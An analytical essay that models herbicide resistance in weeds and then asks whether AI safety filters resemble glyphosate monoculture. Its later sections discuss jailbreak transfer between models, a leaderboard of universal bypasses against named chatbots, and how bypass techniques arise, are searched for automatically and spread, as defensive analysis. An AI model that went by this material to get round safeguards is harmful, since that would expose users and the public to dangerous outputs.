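Suppose farmers spray a share u of a weed population, and the spray kills a fraction k of the susceptible plants it reaches but no resistant ones. Of the susceptible plants, a share 1 − u is not sprayed and another u(1 − k) survives the spray, so the total share that survives is 1 − uk. If each survivor sets the same amount of seed and the seed mixes through the whole population, the ratio of resistant to susceptible plants grows each season by a factor of 1/(1 − uk).

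A realistic value for k is 0.95. *Deciphering the evolution of herbicide resistance in weeds* (Délye, Jasieniuk and Le Corre, 2013) reports kill rates of 90% to over 99% for herbicides in general, and *Herbicide resistant weeds may threaten wheat production in India* reports 85% to 95%. The table assumes that one plant in ten million is resistant at the start and shows how long resistant plants take to pass 20% of the population. At that point, a spray that used to kill 95% of the weeds kills 76%. The last column adds a fitness cost.

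| Share sprayed | Growth in the ratio each season | Seasons to pass 20% | Seasons if resistant plants set 30% less seed on unsprayed land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 23 | 31 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 148 | never |

In this model, coverage matters far more than the rarity of resistance genes, although some experts had taken comfort from that rarity. Under full coverage, making resistant plants a hundred times rarer at the start, at one in a billion, delays resistance passing 20% by only two seasons, from the fifth to the seventh. Halving the coverage delays it by 18 seasons.

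The model may also explain glyphosate's good early record. Weeds that emerged too late to be sprayed before planting kept u low, even on a farm that used glyphosate every year, until spraying over resistant crops raised it. In the model, raising coverage from 50% to 90% brings resistance forward from the 23rd season to the eighth. The 23 seasons are close to the 22 years before the first reported case only by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen, but the change in farming practice did favour earlier resistance. A modelling study of ryegrass, *Why was resistance to shorter acting pre emergence herbicides slower to evolve* (2016), found a similar effect. Herbicides applied before the crop came up reached fewer of the successive batches of weeds, so farmers had to add other effective controls, and resistance evolved more slowly.

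### Why unsprayed land slows resistance

A refuge, an area left unsprayed, dilutes the survivors of spraying. When farmers spray 90% of a population, 4.5% of the original susceptible plants survive on the sprayed land and 10% on the unsprayed land. The refuge therefore supplies more than two-thirds of the susceptible seed for the next season.

Leaving half the weeds unsprayed also limits how much repeated spraying speeds up resistance. If farmers spray the same plants twice, and each spray independently kills 95% of susceptible plants, only one susceptible plant in 400 survives on the sprayed land. With full coverage, resistance then passes 20% in three seasons instead of five. With half the population unsprayed, it takes 22 seasons instead of 23, because susceptible plants in the unsprayed half keep the ratio of resistant to susceptible plants from more than doubling each year, however thoroughly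 farmers treat the other half.

All of this assumes that the population is well mixed. An unsprayed meadow does not slow resistance in a field that its pollen and seed never reach, so a farmer who sprays all of an isolated field is in the top row of the table whatever the neighbours do. Even if a herbicide is not used everywhere, resistance needs only a resistant plant and complete, repeated spraying in the same place.

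Spraying one herbicide over a larger area makes it more likely that some plant there is resistant. If the trait occurs in one plant in ten million, a single field of a million seedlings probably has none, but roughly a hundred in every thousand such fields will have at least one resistant plant. Resistance can also spread from where it evolved, and Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues list contaminated seed, grain and machinery among the ways this happens.

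Resistance can also spread from fields into the surrounding land that serves as a refuge for susceptible plants. In *High Levels of Glyphosate Resistance in Conyza canadensis*, Beres, Ernst and colleagues (2018) collected horseweed seed from 74 plants in Ohio and Iowa, some from soybean fields and some from non-agricultural sites. They found high resistance at both kinds of site, so land outside the fields was no longer a dependable source of susceptible plants.

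Whether such land recovers depends on the fitness cost, which is how much worse resistant plants do than susceptible ones without the herbicide. In the last column of the table, a 30% loss of seed makes no visible difference at 90% coverage, because resistant plants rarely grow where there is no herbicide. At 10% coverage, the same loss stops resistance from spreading. In horseweed, the fitness cost may be small or zero. For *No evidence for early fitness penalty in glyphosate‐resistant biotypes of Conyza canadensis*, Beres, Owen and Snow (2019) grew plants from 26 Iowa populations without glyphosate, including some from populations that survived 40 times the effective dose. They found no early disadvantage in the resistant plants, though early growth is only part of a plant's life. But in common morning glory, *An examination of fitness costs of glyphosate resistance* (2015) found that without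 herbicide, susceptible plants produced more seed that could germinate than resistant plants did.

### What the model leaves out

Most weeds grow from a bank of seed in the soil, some of it years old. Old seed was produced before the most recent sprays, so the plants that grow from it are less likely to be resistant. In theory this slows the spread of resistance, although field evidence is scarce. The seed bank also prolongs resistance once it has developed, because resistant seed keeps sprouting after the spraying has stopped.

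In the model, resistance is also a single trait that fully protects any plant carrying it. This is often wrong for glyphosate, as the many cases of creeping resistance show. Délye and colleagues warn that single-gene models cannot describe resistance that depends on many genes, which they considered the main kind for glyphosate at the time. If traits that give weak resistance are common at the start, a population can begin to shift immediately rather than only after a rare plant has multiplied.

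The effect of adding a second herbicide depends on how farmers apply it. Suppose they mix both chemicals in one tank, and the only weeds that survive are those the spray missed or other leaves sheltered. The second herbicide kills any glyphosate-resistant plant the spray reaches, so resistance to glyphosate gives no advantage and the ratio of resistant to susceptible weeds stays the same.

Now suppose that farmers apply the second herbicide weeks earlier and that it kills 95% of all seedlings, whether or not they resist glyphosate. Glyphosate still multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible plants by 20, but only a twentieth as many plants of either kind remain. A rare resistant plant is more likely to die before it sets seed, and the farmer sees few weeds in any case. Kniss cites field evidence, including a study of Illinois farms, that mixtures make resistance less likely.

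### Twenty-five years of herbicide trials

Universities across North America run field trials every year to rate how well herbicides control common weeds. In *The silver bullet that wasn't*, Landau, Bradley and colleagues (2023) combined trials from 24 institutions, covering 1996 to 2021, into one database. It held nearly 8 million observations, according to the University of Illinois' release on the study. The researchers kept the fields that had tested glyphosate every year, which left data from 11 institutions in nine American states and one Canadian province. They followed seven troublesome weeds of maize and soybeans: two ragweeds, horseweed, lambsquarters, Palmer amaranth, velvetleaf and waterhemp.

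Control by glyphosate alone fell for all seven weed species. Most showed signs of adaptation within two or three years, and control of the worst-affected species fell by 31.6% per decade. Results also became less consistent. In the mid-1990s glyphosate gave nearly complete control in most plots, but later control often dropped below 50% or even 30%. Where researchers had first applied a herbicide that works on the target weed before it emerges, control hardly changed, falling by at most 4.4% per decade for any species.

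A decline within two or three years is too fast for the simple model. If one plant in ten million is resistant at the start, fewer than one in a thousand is resistant after three seasons, even with full coverage, and nobody rating a plot would notice so few. Common traits that give weak resistance could explain an early decline. The steady decline in the averages fits the model better, because the average falls gradually when individual fields fail suddenly but in different years. Such failures would also produce the growing inconsistency that Landau and colleagues found.

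Some of the decline may not be resistance in the strict sense. Velvetleaf and lambsquarters followed the same trend as the others, yet nobody had confirmed a glyphosate-resistant population of either species anywhere. Landau suggested that 25 years of herbicide use, or changes in climate over the same period, might have favoured plants with larger leaves or earlier emergence, traits that could help them survive a spray.

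The large gap between 31.6% and 4.4% is evidence about weed control more than about evolution. The trials evaluated herbicides year by year, rather than comparing weed populations exposed to glyphosate alone with others exposed to two herbicides over 25 years. A good herbicide applied before glyphosate would keep the ratings high even if every surviving weed had become resistant to glyphosate, because it would have killed most of the weeds already. The trials show that farmers who added such a herbicide would have kept their fields much cleaner, but they provide little evidence about how much longer glyphosate itself would have remained effective.

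### Resistance without engineered crops

Australia's record is hard to explain if engineered crops caused the resistance. Scientists there were the first to report 17 of the 62 glyphosate-resistant species, compared with 11 for scientists in the United States. The first of those 17, rigid ryegrass, evolved resistance without engineered crops. Spain has no glyphosate-resistant crops, yet scientists there were the first to report four of the 62 species.

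This is partly because both countries have strong research groups looking for resistance. But farmers can use a lot of glyphosate without growing engineered crops. It accounts for about a third of all herbicide use in Europe and 78% in Greece, and European farmers apply it to 30–50% of agricultural land. Of the 557 situations in which scientists have reported resistance, 98 are in orchards, vineyards and other perennial crops, and another 41 are along roadsides, railways and similar places. A grower can spray the ground under the same trees year after year, with no change of crop to interrupt the routine.

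These cases fit the idea that resistance required repeated glyphosate use in one place with too little other weed control. They count against the idea that it required engineered crops or near-total national coverage. Engineered crops did make this reliance on glyphosate possible over a much larger area. *Farming without Glyphosate?* calculates that over 70% of the glyphosate used worldwide from 1974 to 2014 was applied in the last ten of those years, which is also when reports of new resistant species were coming in fastest.

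Heavy use has not always produced resistance. Despite many years of selection, black-grass, a serious weed of European cereals, had no reported case of field resistance to glyphosate when *Interpopulation variability and adaptive potential for reduced glyphosate sensitivity in Alopecurus myosuroides* (2017) appeared. When the researchers bred from plants that survived low doses, the selected lines became only 1.2 to 1.5 times as tolerant. The variation was heritable, so the species could adapt, but apparently not by much.

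Mexico is a different kind of exception. Farmers there had grown engineered cotton for two decades, and *Evaluation of the Impact of Genetically Modified Cotton After 20 Years* (2018) found no reports of weeds resistant to the herbicides they used on it. It suggests that ploughing, cultivating between the rows and weeding by hand may be the reason. This is plausible because these methods kill resistant and susceptible plants alike. However, Mexico has limited capacity to survey for resistance, so some cases may have gone unreported.

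### Herbicides that failed faster

The number of weed species resistant to a herbicide doesn't depend only on how much it is used. Glyphosate is the most used herbicide, but it ranks second in resistant species to atrazine, a maize herbicide first sold in 1959, which has 66. The gap is wider for whole modes of action. In the United States, Kniss found 17 species resistant to glyphosate by 2015, after about 3 billion applications to six crops since 1990. There were 51 species resistant to ALS inhibitors and 27 resistant to the group of photosynthesis blockers that includes atrazine, after a combined 3.2 billion applications. That is roughly six resistant species per billion applications of glyphosate and 24 per billion for the other two groups together.

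The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older herbicides. Kniss counted every species known to be resistant by 2015 but only the applications made from 1990 onwards. Farmers had already been using atrazine for three decades by 1990, and nine of the 11 American cases confirmed before 1980 involved atrazine or a similar herbicide. Correcting for this would narrow the gap but probably not close it, because ALS inhibitors account for most of the resistant species and came into use much later than atrazine.

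The reason seems to lie mainly in the target enzymes. Délye and colleagues report that as many as 12 different substitutions at one position in the enzyme that ALS inhibitors block can give resistance. Glyphosate's target has far fewer useful changes available. At the other extreme, after 1.3 billion applications, only one American species had evolved resistance to the herbicides that block synthesis of very-long-chain fatty acids. Farmers apply most of these herbicides before weeds emerge and usually follow them with others, so resistance may be rare partly because of those later herbicides as well as the chemistry.

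Differences this large mean that one widely used herbicide can fail much sooner than another under similar pressure. They also affect how to judge reliance on glyphosate, because in soybeans and cotton it replaced herbicides that weeds overcome more easily. Kniss found that across all herbicides, the number of newly resistant species in the United States fell from 5.7 a year before 2005 to 3.4 a year afterwards. New cases of ALS resistance dropped from three species a year to one after 2000, while new cases of glyphosate resistance continued at about 0.9 species a year. On these figures, dependence on glyphosate shifted resistance from other herbicides to glyphosate without obviously increasing the total.

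Kniss does not claim that glyphosate caused the slowdown. The weeds most able to evolve resistance to the older herbicides may already have done so, and we can't observe what would have happened if US farmers had never adopted the engineered crops. Counting species also gives a rare roadside weed the same weight as Palmer amaranth. A farmer whose cotton is full of resistant Palmer amaranth can no longer use glyphosate against the weed that matters most, even if fewer new species are becoming resistant nationwide.

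## Are AI safety filters as uniform as glyphosate use was?

Glyphosate made up 76% of all herbicide treatments on American soybeans in 2005. No AI company has that large a share of chatbot use, though the top three together have more. In October 2026, ChatGPT received 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, according to the Similarweb estimates in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). ChatGPT's share is lower by other measures. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* puts it at 46.4% of users in May, when ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later.

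The formula Kniss used for herbicide diversity gives the October visits a score between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on how the last 7% divides among the four smaller chatbots. The seven chatbots are therefore about as diverse as three with equal traffic. The example crop with 76% glyphosate scored 2.7, and American maize scored 6.8. Counting companies this way is crude, partly because web visits leave out phone apps and the many businesses that reach the same models through their own software. The score would also be higher if companies run a different filter for each model, and lower if rival companies' filters fail on the same prompts.

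AI safety filters are more alike than the number of products suggests. A business that builds a service on another company's model also gets that model's trained refusals. A developer with its own model can download an open classifier, such as WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, and can train refusals on public collections of examples. The size of the effect is unknown, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many companies use filters made by someone else.

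### One shared filter or many similar ones

If a million people use a product with one filter, a bypass that one of them finds should work for most of the others. If two companies train their filters in similar ways, a bypass for one product may also work on the other, even if the companies share no software. Market shares measure how many people depend on the same filter, but researchers have to try the same bypasses on several filters to find out whether they fail alike.

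Computer security experts argued about the dangers of shared software long before chatbots. In 2002, Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that this left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks at the same time. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread quickly because the next machine was likely to be similar. Since adding more computers with the same flaw would not help, Geer and colleagues recommended using several kinds of system, just as farmers grow more than one crop to protect against blight. Their publisher, a computer industry association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, stated that the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

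Uniformity causes a different problem in a field of identical potatoes than it did with glyphosate. A rot that can kill one of the potatoes can kill them all, so uniformity determines how much is lost to a single weakness. With glyphosate, uniform use affected how soon resistant weeds became common. An AI filter could have either problem without the other. For example, somebody might find a bypass by luck on the day a product is released, and it would work on every copy of the filter without any selection having taken place.

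Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later thought the case against monoculture was too simple. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) points out that the Storm worm reached only 1–10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. He adds that diversity costs money, and that one system secured by experts can be safer than two looked after by amateurs. Two or three suppliers also provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers traditionally grow. This last objection applies to chatbots too, since three companies receive 93% of the web visits.

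A stronger defence of monoculture came out of an October 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), sorts attacks by the source of the weakness. Configuration attacks use mistakes in how a computer is set up. Standard software reduces these, because experts can check one configuration carefully and copy it everywhere. Technology attacks use flaws in the software itself, and standard software makes these worse. In trust attacks, an intruder exploits a machine that the rest of the network trusts. Mixed systems can increase this risk, since the weakest machine may let the intruder into all the others.

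The workshop recommended automated diversity to protect standard software against technology attacks. Each computer runs the same program but arranges it randomly in memory, so an attack written for one copy usually crashes another copy instead of letting the intruder in. Birman and Schneider (2009) conclude in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture with this protection is a sensible defence. Their case depends partly on the claim that configuration mistakes are the most common weakness, which the workshop believed but had no data to confirm.

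A small company that wrote its own filter would probably repeat mistakes that a large developer has already corrected, so sharing a good filter is useful. A developer might also be able to diversify a filter automatically, by training several versions and giving different users different ones. This would help only if the versions failed on different prompts.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nobody attacks it and nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

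If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had made its own ranking, its favourite might have been somebody else, who was still free. Write π₁ and π₂ for the true values of the candidates that one ranking puts first and second, and σ₁ for the value of the candidate that an independent, equally accurate ranking puts first. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that

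E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

When the two rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice on the same list. So if the rankings are equally accurate, the firm that chooses second does better with its own ranking than with a copy of its rival's.

Suppose the algorithm gradually improves. At some level of accuracy, its advantage exactly makes up for the lost second opinion, so a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with or without it. The model's other main assumption is that a rival with a more accurate ranking leaves worse candidates behind, so both firms are worse off than if neither had the algorithm. When the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, but together they hire worse people than they would if neither used it.

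Shared components can harm applicants too. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) studied whether systems that share components reject the same people, and according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), the results support the idea that they do. Suppose two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of applicants are wrongly rejected by both, but if their mistakes coincide completely, 10% are.

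Two papers from 2026 question how harmful algorithmic monoculture is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which is mainly about hiring, objects to relying on a quick analogy with agriculture and doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that some people will be shut out everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* calculates a limit on how much welfare one kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models.

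The hiring results do not transfer directly to filters. A duplicate ranking is wasteful because two firms can't hire the same person, but filters don't compete for prompts. Similar failures can be an advantage when filters guard separate products, since somebody who wants a harmful answer needs only one filter to fail. If two filters each miss 10% of attempts independently, 19% of attempts get past at least one of them, but if they miss the same attempts, only 10% do. Similar failures are a disadvantage when both filters check the same exchange, because independent filters would let 1% of attempts through and identical filters would let 10% through.

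### How well bypasses transfer

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether training a model again gives it different weaknesses. For each of 25 collections of training text, they took three models from separate runs of the main training. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models. They gave every model 3,212 harmful prompts that contained bypasses, collected 20 answers to each, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

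| What a pair of models shared | Correlation between their failure rates, prompt by prompt | Success on the second model of the prompts that worked best on the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same main training run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither text nor run | 0.779 | 91.9% |

The last column shows how well the most successful tenth of prompts against one model worked on the other, as a percentage of their success on the first. Changing only the order of the safety examples made almost no difference, so a developer could not get useful diversity by repeating safety training alone. Repeating the main training, which is far more expensive, did change which prompts worked. The most effective of 91 bypass templates against one model was also the most effective against the other in only 27% of model pairs from separate runs, compared with 67% of pairs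 from the same run. Even so, the best prompts lost only about 7% of their success between separate runs.

These were small models with no separate classifier, and all 150 learned to refuse from the same examples. Rival companies' filters probably have less in common. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models from three families and found that bypasses never transferred weakly between very similar models. Two models counted as similar if harmless prompts that were close together in one model's representations were also close together in the other's. Some less similar pairs also showed strong transfer, so training a model differently does not guarantee different weaknesses.

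Models from different companies seem to make similar mistakes in ordinary work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This happened more often when they shared a developer or architecture, or when both were accurate. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a closer correlation between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, warns that "vendor labels are weak evidence of independence", because companies train on overlapping public text and test their models on the same benchmarks.

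Leading filters from different developers won't necessarily become more alike as they improve, because a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists bypasses. Davies reported that scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance in the AI Security Institute's tests, and attributed the improvements in safeguards to engineering work. Two models can therefore make the same mistakes in chemistry while one has a much better filter for chemical weapons.

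Attacks from a contest described in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) transferred poorly between current commercial models. People competed for up to $6,500 in prizes by trying to make an AI agent at a simulated bank send money to someone its rules did not allow. Uchibeke later tried their attacks on 14 models from eight companies. Of 2,809 attacks, 73 beat at least one model, and the most successful one beat five. This is weaker evidence of diversity among the models than it looks, because most of the attacks failed everywhere and two contestants' sessions produced half of the successes. A bypass that barely works on one model is also unlikely to work on another, as Angell and colleagues found. In addition, the task concerned payments rather than harmful answers, and Uchibeke's company promotes a separate check on such payments.

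### The same attacks on four leading models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared the filters of four large companies. The team started with 67 components of bypasses, most of them adapted from public sources. They randomly combined these into 1,000 bypasses, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tested the bypasses on harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. The full set contained 360 requests, but early rounds used only a few so that the team could discard weak bypasses without running them all. A bypass counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

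| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Universal bypasses among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Of the same 500 expert combinations, 77% included a universal bypass for Grok and 46% included one for Gemini, but none included one for Claude or GPT. The four filters therefore do not all fail on the same inputs. The security company F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest in its own security ranking.

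The test shows a large difference in strength, but it doesn't show that the two strongest filters have different weaknesses, because it found no universal bypass for either. Timm and colleagues used only attacks prepared in advance, leaving out methods that adjust an attack to the target's answers, which they say can work particularly well against the strongest systems. Their automatic scoring also missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised, enough to hide a bypass that was only just universal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the costs apply to somebody using FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices.

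Grok and Gemini shared some weaknesses. Some components raised the success rate on both models and in every field, while the effect of others depended on the model or the subject. Timm and colleagues adapted published bypasses instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. They think the underlying method transfers. Two filters might therefore reject different sentences but share a general weakness that a test with fixed wording would not reveal.

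Even a single company's filter can protect strongly in one subject and very little in another. The expert combinations included ten universal bypasses for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other fields the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. In an example from Davies, testers took about five hours to find a bypass for biological misuse but ten minutes to find one for other harmful content.

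### Coverage, repetition and reliance

AI safety filters most clearly resemble glyphosate in how repeatedly they are applied. A weed might be exposed to the herbicide a few times in a season, whereas a filter that checks every exchange runs continuously for every user of the product. Hardly any developer would switch it off for a season so that ordinary prompts could become common again.

No single filter covers the whole industry, since even the most popular chatbot has only about half of consumer use. In weeds, unsprayed land slowed resistance because its susceptible seed diluted the resistant seed. Prompts have no obvious equivalent, since ordinary questions to Gemini do not displace a bypass for ChatGPT. Within one product, nearly every request meets that product's filter, although its strictness may vary between users. Each product is therefore more like an isolated field sprayed completely,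 and the different filters on other products do little to protect it.

Companies differ most in how far they rely on a single defence. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look less like the soybean fields that received only glyphosate. But layers count as different only if they fail on different prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven safeguards around the same model and could not show that any two were independent. The same harmful requests tended to get past different safeguards, but the overlap was about as large as between two runs of the attack with no safeguard. Much of it may therefore arise because some requests are easier to get answered than others, and the experiment could not measure how much came from the safeguards.

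## Do ways around a filter arise and spread as resistance genes do?

Resistant weeds take over a field because they survive the spray and leave resistant offspring. A way around a filter has no offspring in the ordinary sense, so it isn't obvious that natural selection can act on it.

In 1970 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by selection to three conditions. Members of a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and some kinds leave more offspring than others because of those differences (unequal success). Lewontin noted that the conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so they can apply to things without genes. American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* has already compared spam filters to the immune system, and spammers to germs that escape recognition by mutating at random.

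### The technique as the unit of selection

If anything evolves in response to a filter, it is the technique, meaning a way of asking that someone can use again. The users themselves don't evolve in response, because a refusal doesn't harm them and their children don't inherit their prompts.

A technique for getting around the filter survives if people keep using it after trying it on the filter. It reproduces when somebody uses it for a new question or passes it on, and it mutates when somebody alters it, deliberately or by misremembering it. It dies out when people stop using it, but this is less final than a plant's death, because a written technique can sit on an old web page for years until somebody tries it again, much as weed seed can lie dormant in soil.

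Bypasses clearly vary, and they are passed on more exactly than traits are in most weeds, because anyone can copy a text without error. A copy should work about as well as the original while the filter stays the same, since the best prompts in Chang and colleagues' experiment kept most of their success even on a separately trained model. But if a developer changes the filter, the copies may all stop working at once.

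Unequal success, which requires that working techniques get copied more than failing ones, is harder to establish. It is automatic in a sprayed field because dead plants set no seed. Among people, a bypass that works won't spread if its finder never reuses it or tells anyone, and people may copy a useless one because it is famous. Users can also misjudge what works. Some bypasses make the model's answers worse, and a person who knows no chemistry might recommend one that produces confident but wrong answers.

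On the whole, people probably do repeat and share what seems to work, so all three conditions hold, though unequal success is the weakest. A filter can therefore make a technique disappear without stopping it every time, because the technique becomes rarer if each use leads, on average, to less than one later use. Partial blocking helps against casual sharing, but not much against one determined person who needs the technique to work only once.

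### How resistance spreads in weeds

A resistant weed in a new place may have evolved there or arrived from somewhere else, and geneticists can often tell which. Kreiner, Giacomini and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple modes of convergent adaptation in the spread of glyphosate-resistant Amaranthus tuberculatus*, sequenced the genomes of 163 waterhemp plants from 19 fields in Missouri, Illinois and two parts of Ontario. Most of the resistant plants had extra copies of the gene for EPSPS. When this gene multiplies, so does a long stretch of DNA around it, and some parts of the stretch end up with more copies than others. Plants that inherited their extra copies from one ancestor should therefore have similar patterns of copy number along the stretch. The table gives the average correlation between the patterns of two plants from the same region, where 1 would mean the parts rank in exactly the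 same order.

| Region | Average correlation | Likely history |
|---|---|---|
| Walpole Island, Ontario | 0.95 | One origin, which spread through the area |
| Essex County, Ontario | 0.56 | Several origins, probably brought in from the United States |
| Missouri and Illinois | 0.47 | Several origins, with a single one dominant in some fields |

The two Ontario populations became resistant in different ways. Walpole's plants belong mainly to the local subspecies and seem to have gained their extra genes through a single event, although Kreiner and colleagues can't tell whether it happened on the island or in a population they did not sample. Essex's plants are almost entirely of western ancestry and most closely resemble those from the westernmost field in Missouri. Farm machinery or animals probably carried their seed to Essex. The Ontario samples came from fields where herbicides had visibly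 failed, so they can be used to trace where resistance came from but not to estimate how common it is.

Horseweed in California also shows both patterns. It usually fertilises itself, so most of its seeds are nearly identical genetically to the parent, and one plant can produce more than 200,000 of them. Wind regularly carries the seeds up to 100 metres and occasionally more than 100 kilometres. In *Evolution and spread of glyphosate resistance in Conyza canadensis in California* (2013), Okada, Hanson and colleagues collected plants from 42 populations in and around the Central Valley and sprayed seedlings from 38 of them with glyphosate. On average, 7% of seedlings from orchards and vineyards in the north survived, compared with 68% in the centre and 88% in the south.

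The most resistant populations fell mainly into three genetic groups, which suggests that resistance had at least three independent origins. The successful lineages then spread between populations. Half of all the plants sampled shared a genetic profile with plants in another population, and the most common profile appeared 159 times, in 15 populations. In simulations by Okada and colleagues, histories in which resistance arose independently in the main lineages fitted the data far better than those in which it passed between lineages by crossing.

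The simulations also suggest that the resistant lineages began to expand 14 to 31 years before the 2010 sampling, though with wide margins of error. Nobody confirmed resistance in California until 2005. Okada and colleagues think that other methods of weed control had kept resistant plants too rare to notice. In 2004 the state restricted several herbicides that can leach into groundwater, and growers in the affected areas relied more on glyphosate. Counties with more land under these restrictions had more resistance, with a correlation of 0.63. But much of that land is in the south of the valley, so other differences between north and south could explain part of the link.

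Harvesters can carry johnsongrass seed, but they probably only partly explain the spread of resistant plants across Argentina, which is often attributed to them. In 2013 Fernández and colleagues compared 46 samples from different parts of the country and found that resistant plants were genetically closer to their susceptible neighbours than to resistant plants in other regions. If machines had carried one resistant strain everywhere, its descendants should have resembled each other.

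How many times resistance arose independently affects what farmers should do. If it arose once, cleaning machinery and stopping the movement of seed might contain it. If it can arise in any field, those measures only slow it down, and every farmer also has to rely less on glyphosate. Kreiner and colleagues recommend both limiting the spread and relying less on glyphosate.

### Independent discovery and sharing

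A developer faces the same choice with bypasses. If only one person in the world is likely to find a bypass, paying that person to report it privately may keep it out of use for a long time. But secrecy achieves very little if a thousand people are about to find it, so the developer then has to fix the underlying weakness.

Ways around a filter seem to spread by copying and also to arise independently. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* describes bloggers who maintain public lists of bypasses that work on leading models, which anyone can copy. It also describes a phrase of a few words that overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months, until July 2024. Finding such a short phrase takes little skill, so many people may have come up with it on their own. That it worked for so long also shows that a bypass can be widely known and still go unrepaired, at least when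 most people use it for jokes.

A developer that keeps records of prompts could compare their wording to estimate how many origins a technique had, much as the waterhemp study used DNA. Two prompts that share a long, odd passage almost certainly have a common source, but if they share only an idea, they may have arisen separately or one may be a paraphrase of the other.

Duplicate reports can also help estimate how many bypasses exist. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team of testers finds 20 bypasses and a second team, working separately, finds 30, including six of the first team's 20. The second team has found 30% of the first team's bypasses. If it also found 30% of all bypasses, the total is about 100. The real number would probably be higher, because both teams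 are likely to find the easy bypasses, which makes the overlap too large. A big overlap would still be a warning that outsiders are finding the same bypasses.

### Blind variation and deliberate search

Mutations in weeds do not arise because the plant needs them, but people who meet a refusal can think about why it happened and choose what to try next. Timm and colleagues' tests of four leading models give some idea of how much this helps. Universal bypasses were about 12 times as common among an experienced red-teamer's combinations as among random ones on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as common on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the two strongest models, neither method found anything, so judgement made no visible difference.

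People can also plan several steps ahead. Creeping resistance builds up in weeds only because the early changes are already useful by themselves, but a person can guess that three elements will work together and combine them, even if each is useless alone. So if no small change gets anyone closer to beating a filter, that protects the developer less than it would protect a herbicide maker.

Failure also has different consequences for weeds and users. A seedling killed by glyphosate passes on no genes, and its death doesn't make the next seedling more resistant. A refused user loses about a minute and may learn which part of the request caused the refusal. Even a user who learns nothing can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a user who made a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent,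 because a filter that catches one version of an idea tends to catch the next version too.

AI systems can now do part of this work. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* notes that one language model can generate variations on an attack against another, even if the attacking model is the smaller of the two. This can make the development of bypasses more like the evolution of resistance in weeds. A program that produces many variants, keeps those that get furthest and varies them again meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and the process doesn't require any understanding of why a variant works. Each generation takes minutes, whereas waterhemp and horseweed have one generation a year.

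Ways around a filter can also spread faster than seed. Scientists first reported glyphosate-resistant waterhemp in Missouri in 2005 and had reported it in 19 states by 2019. A working bypass posted online can reach users in every country within hours, including people who could never have found it themselves.

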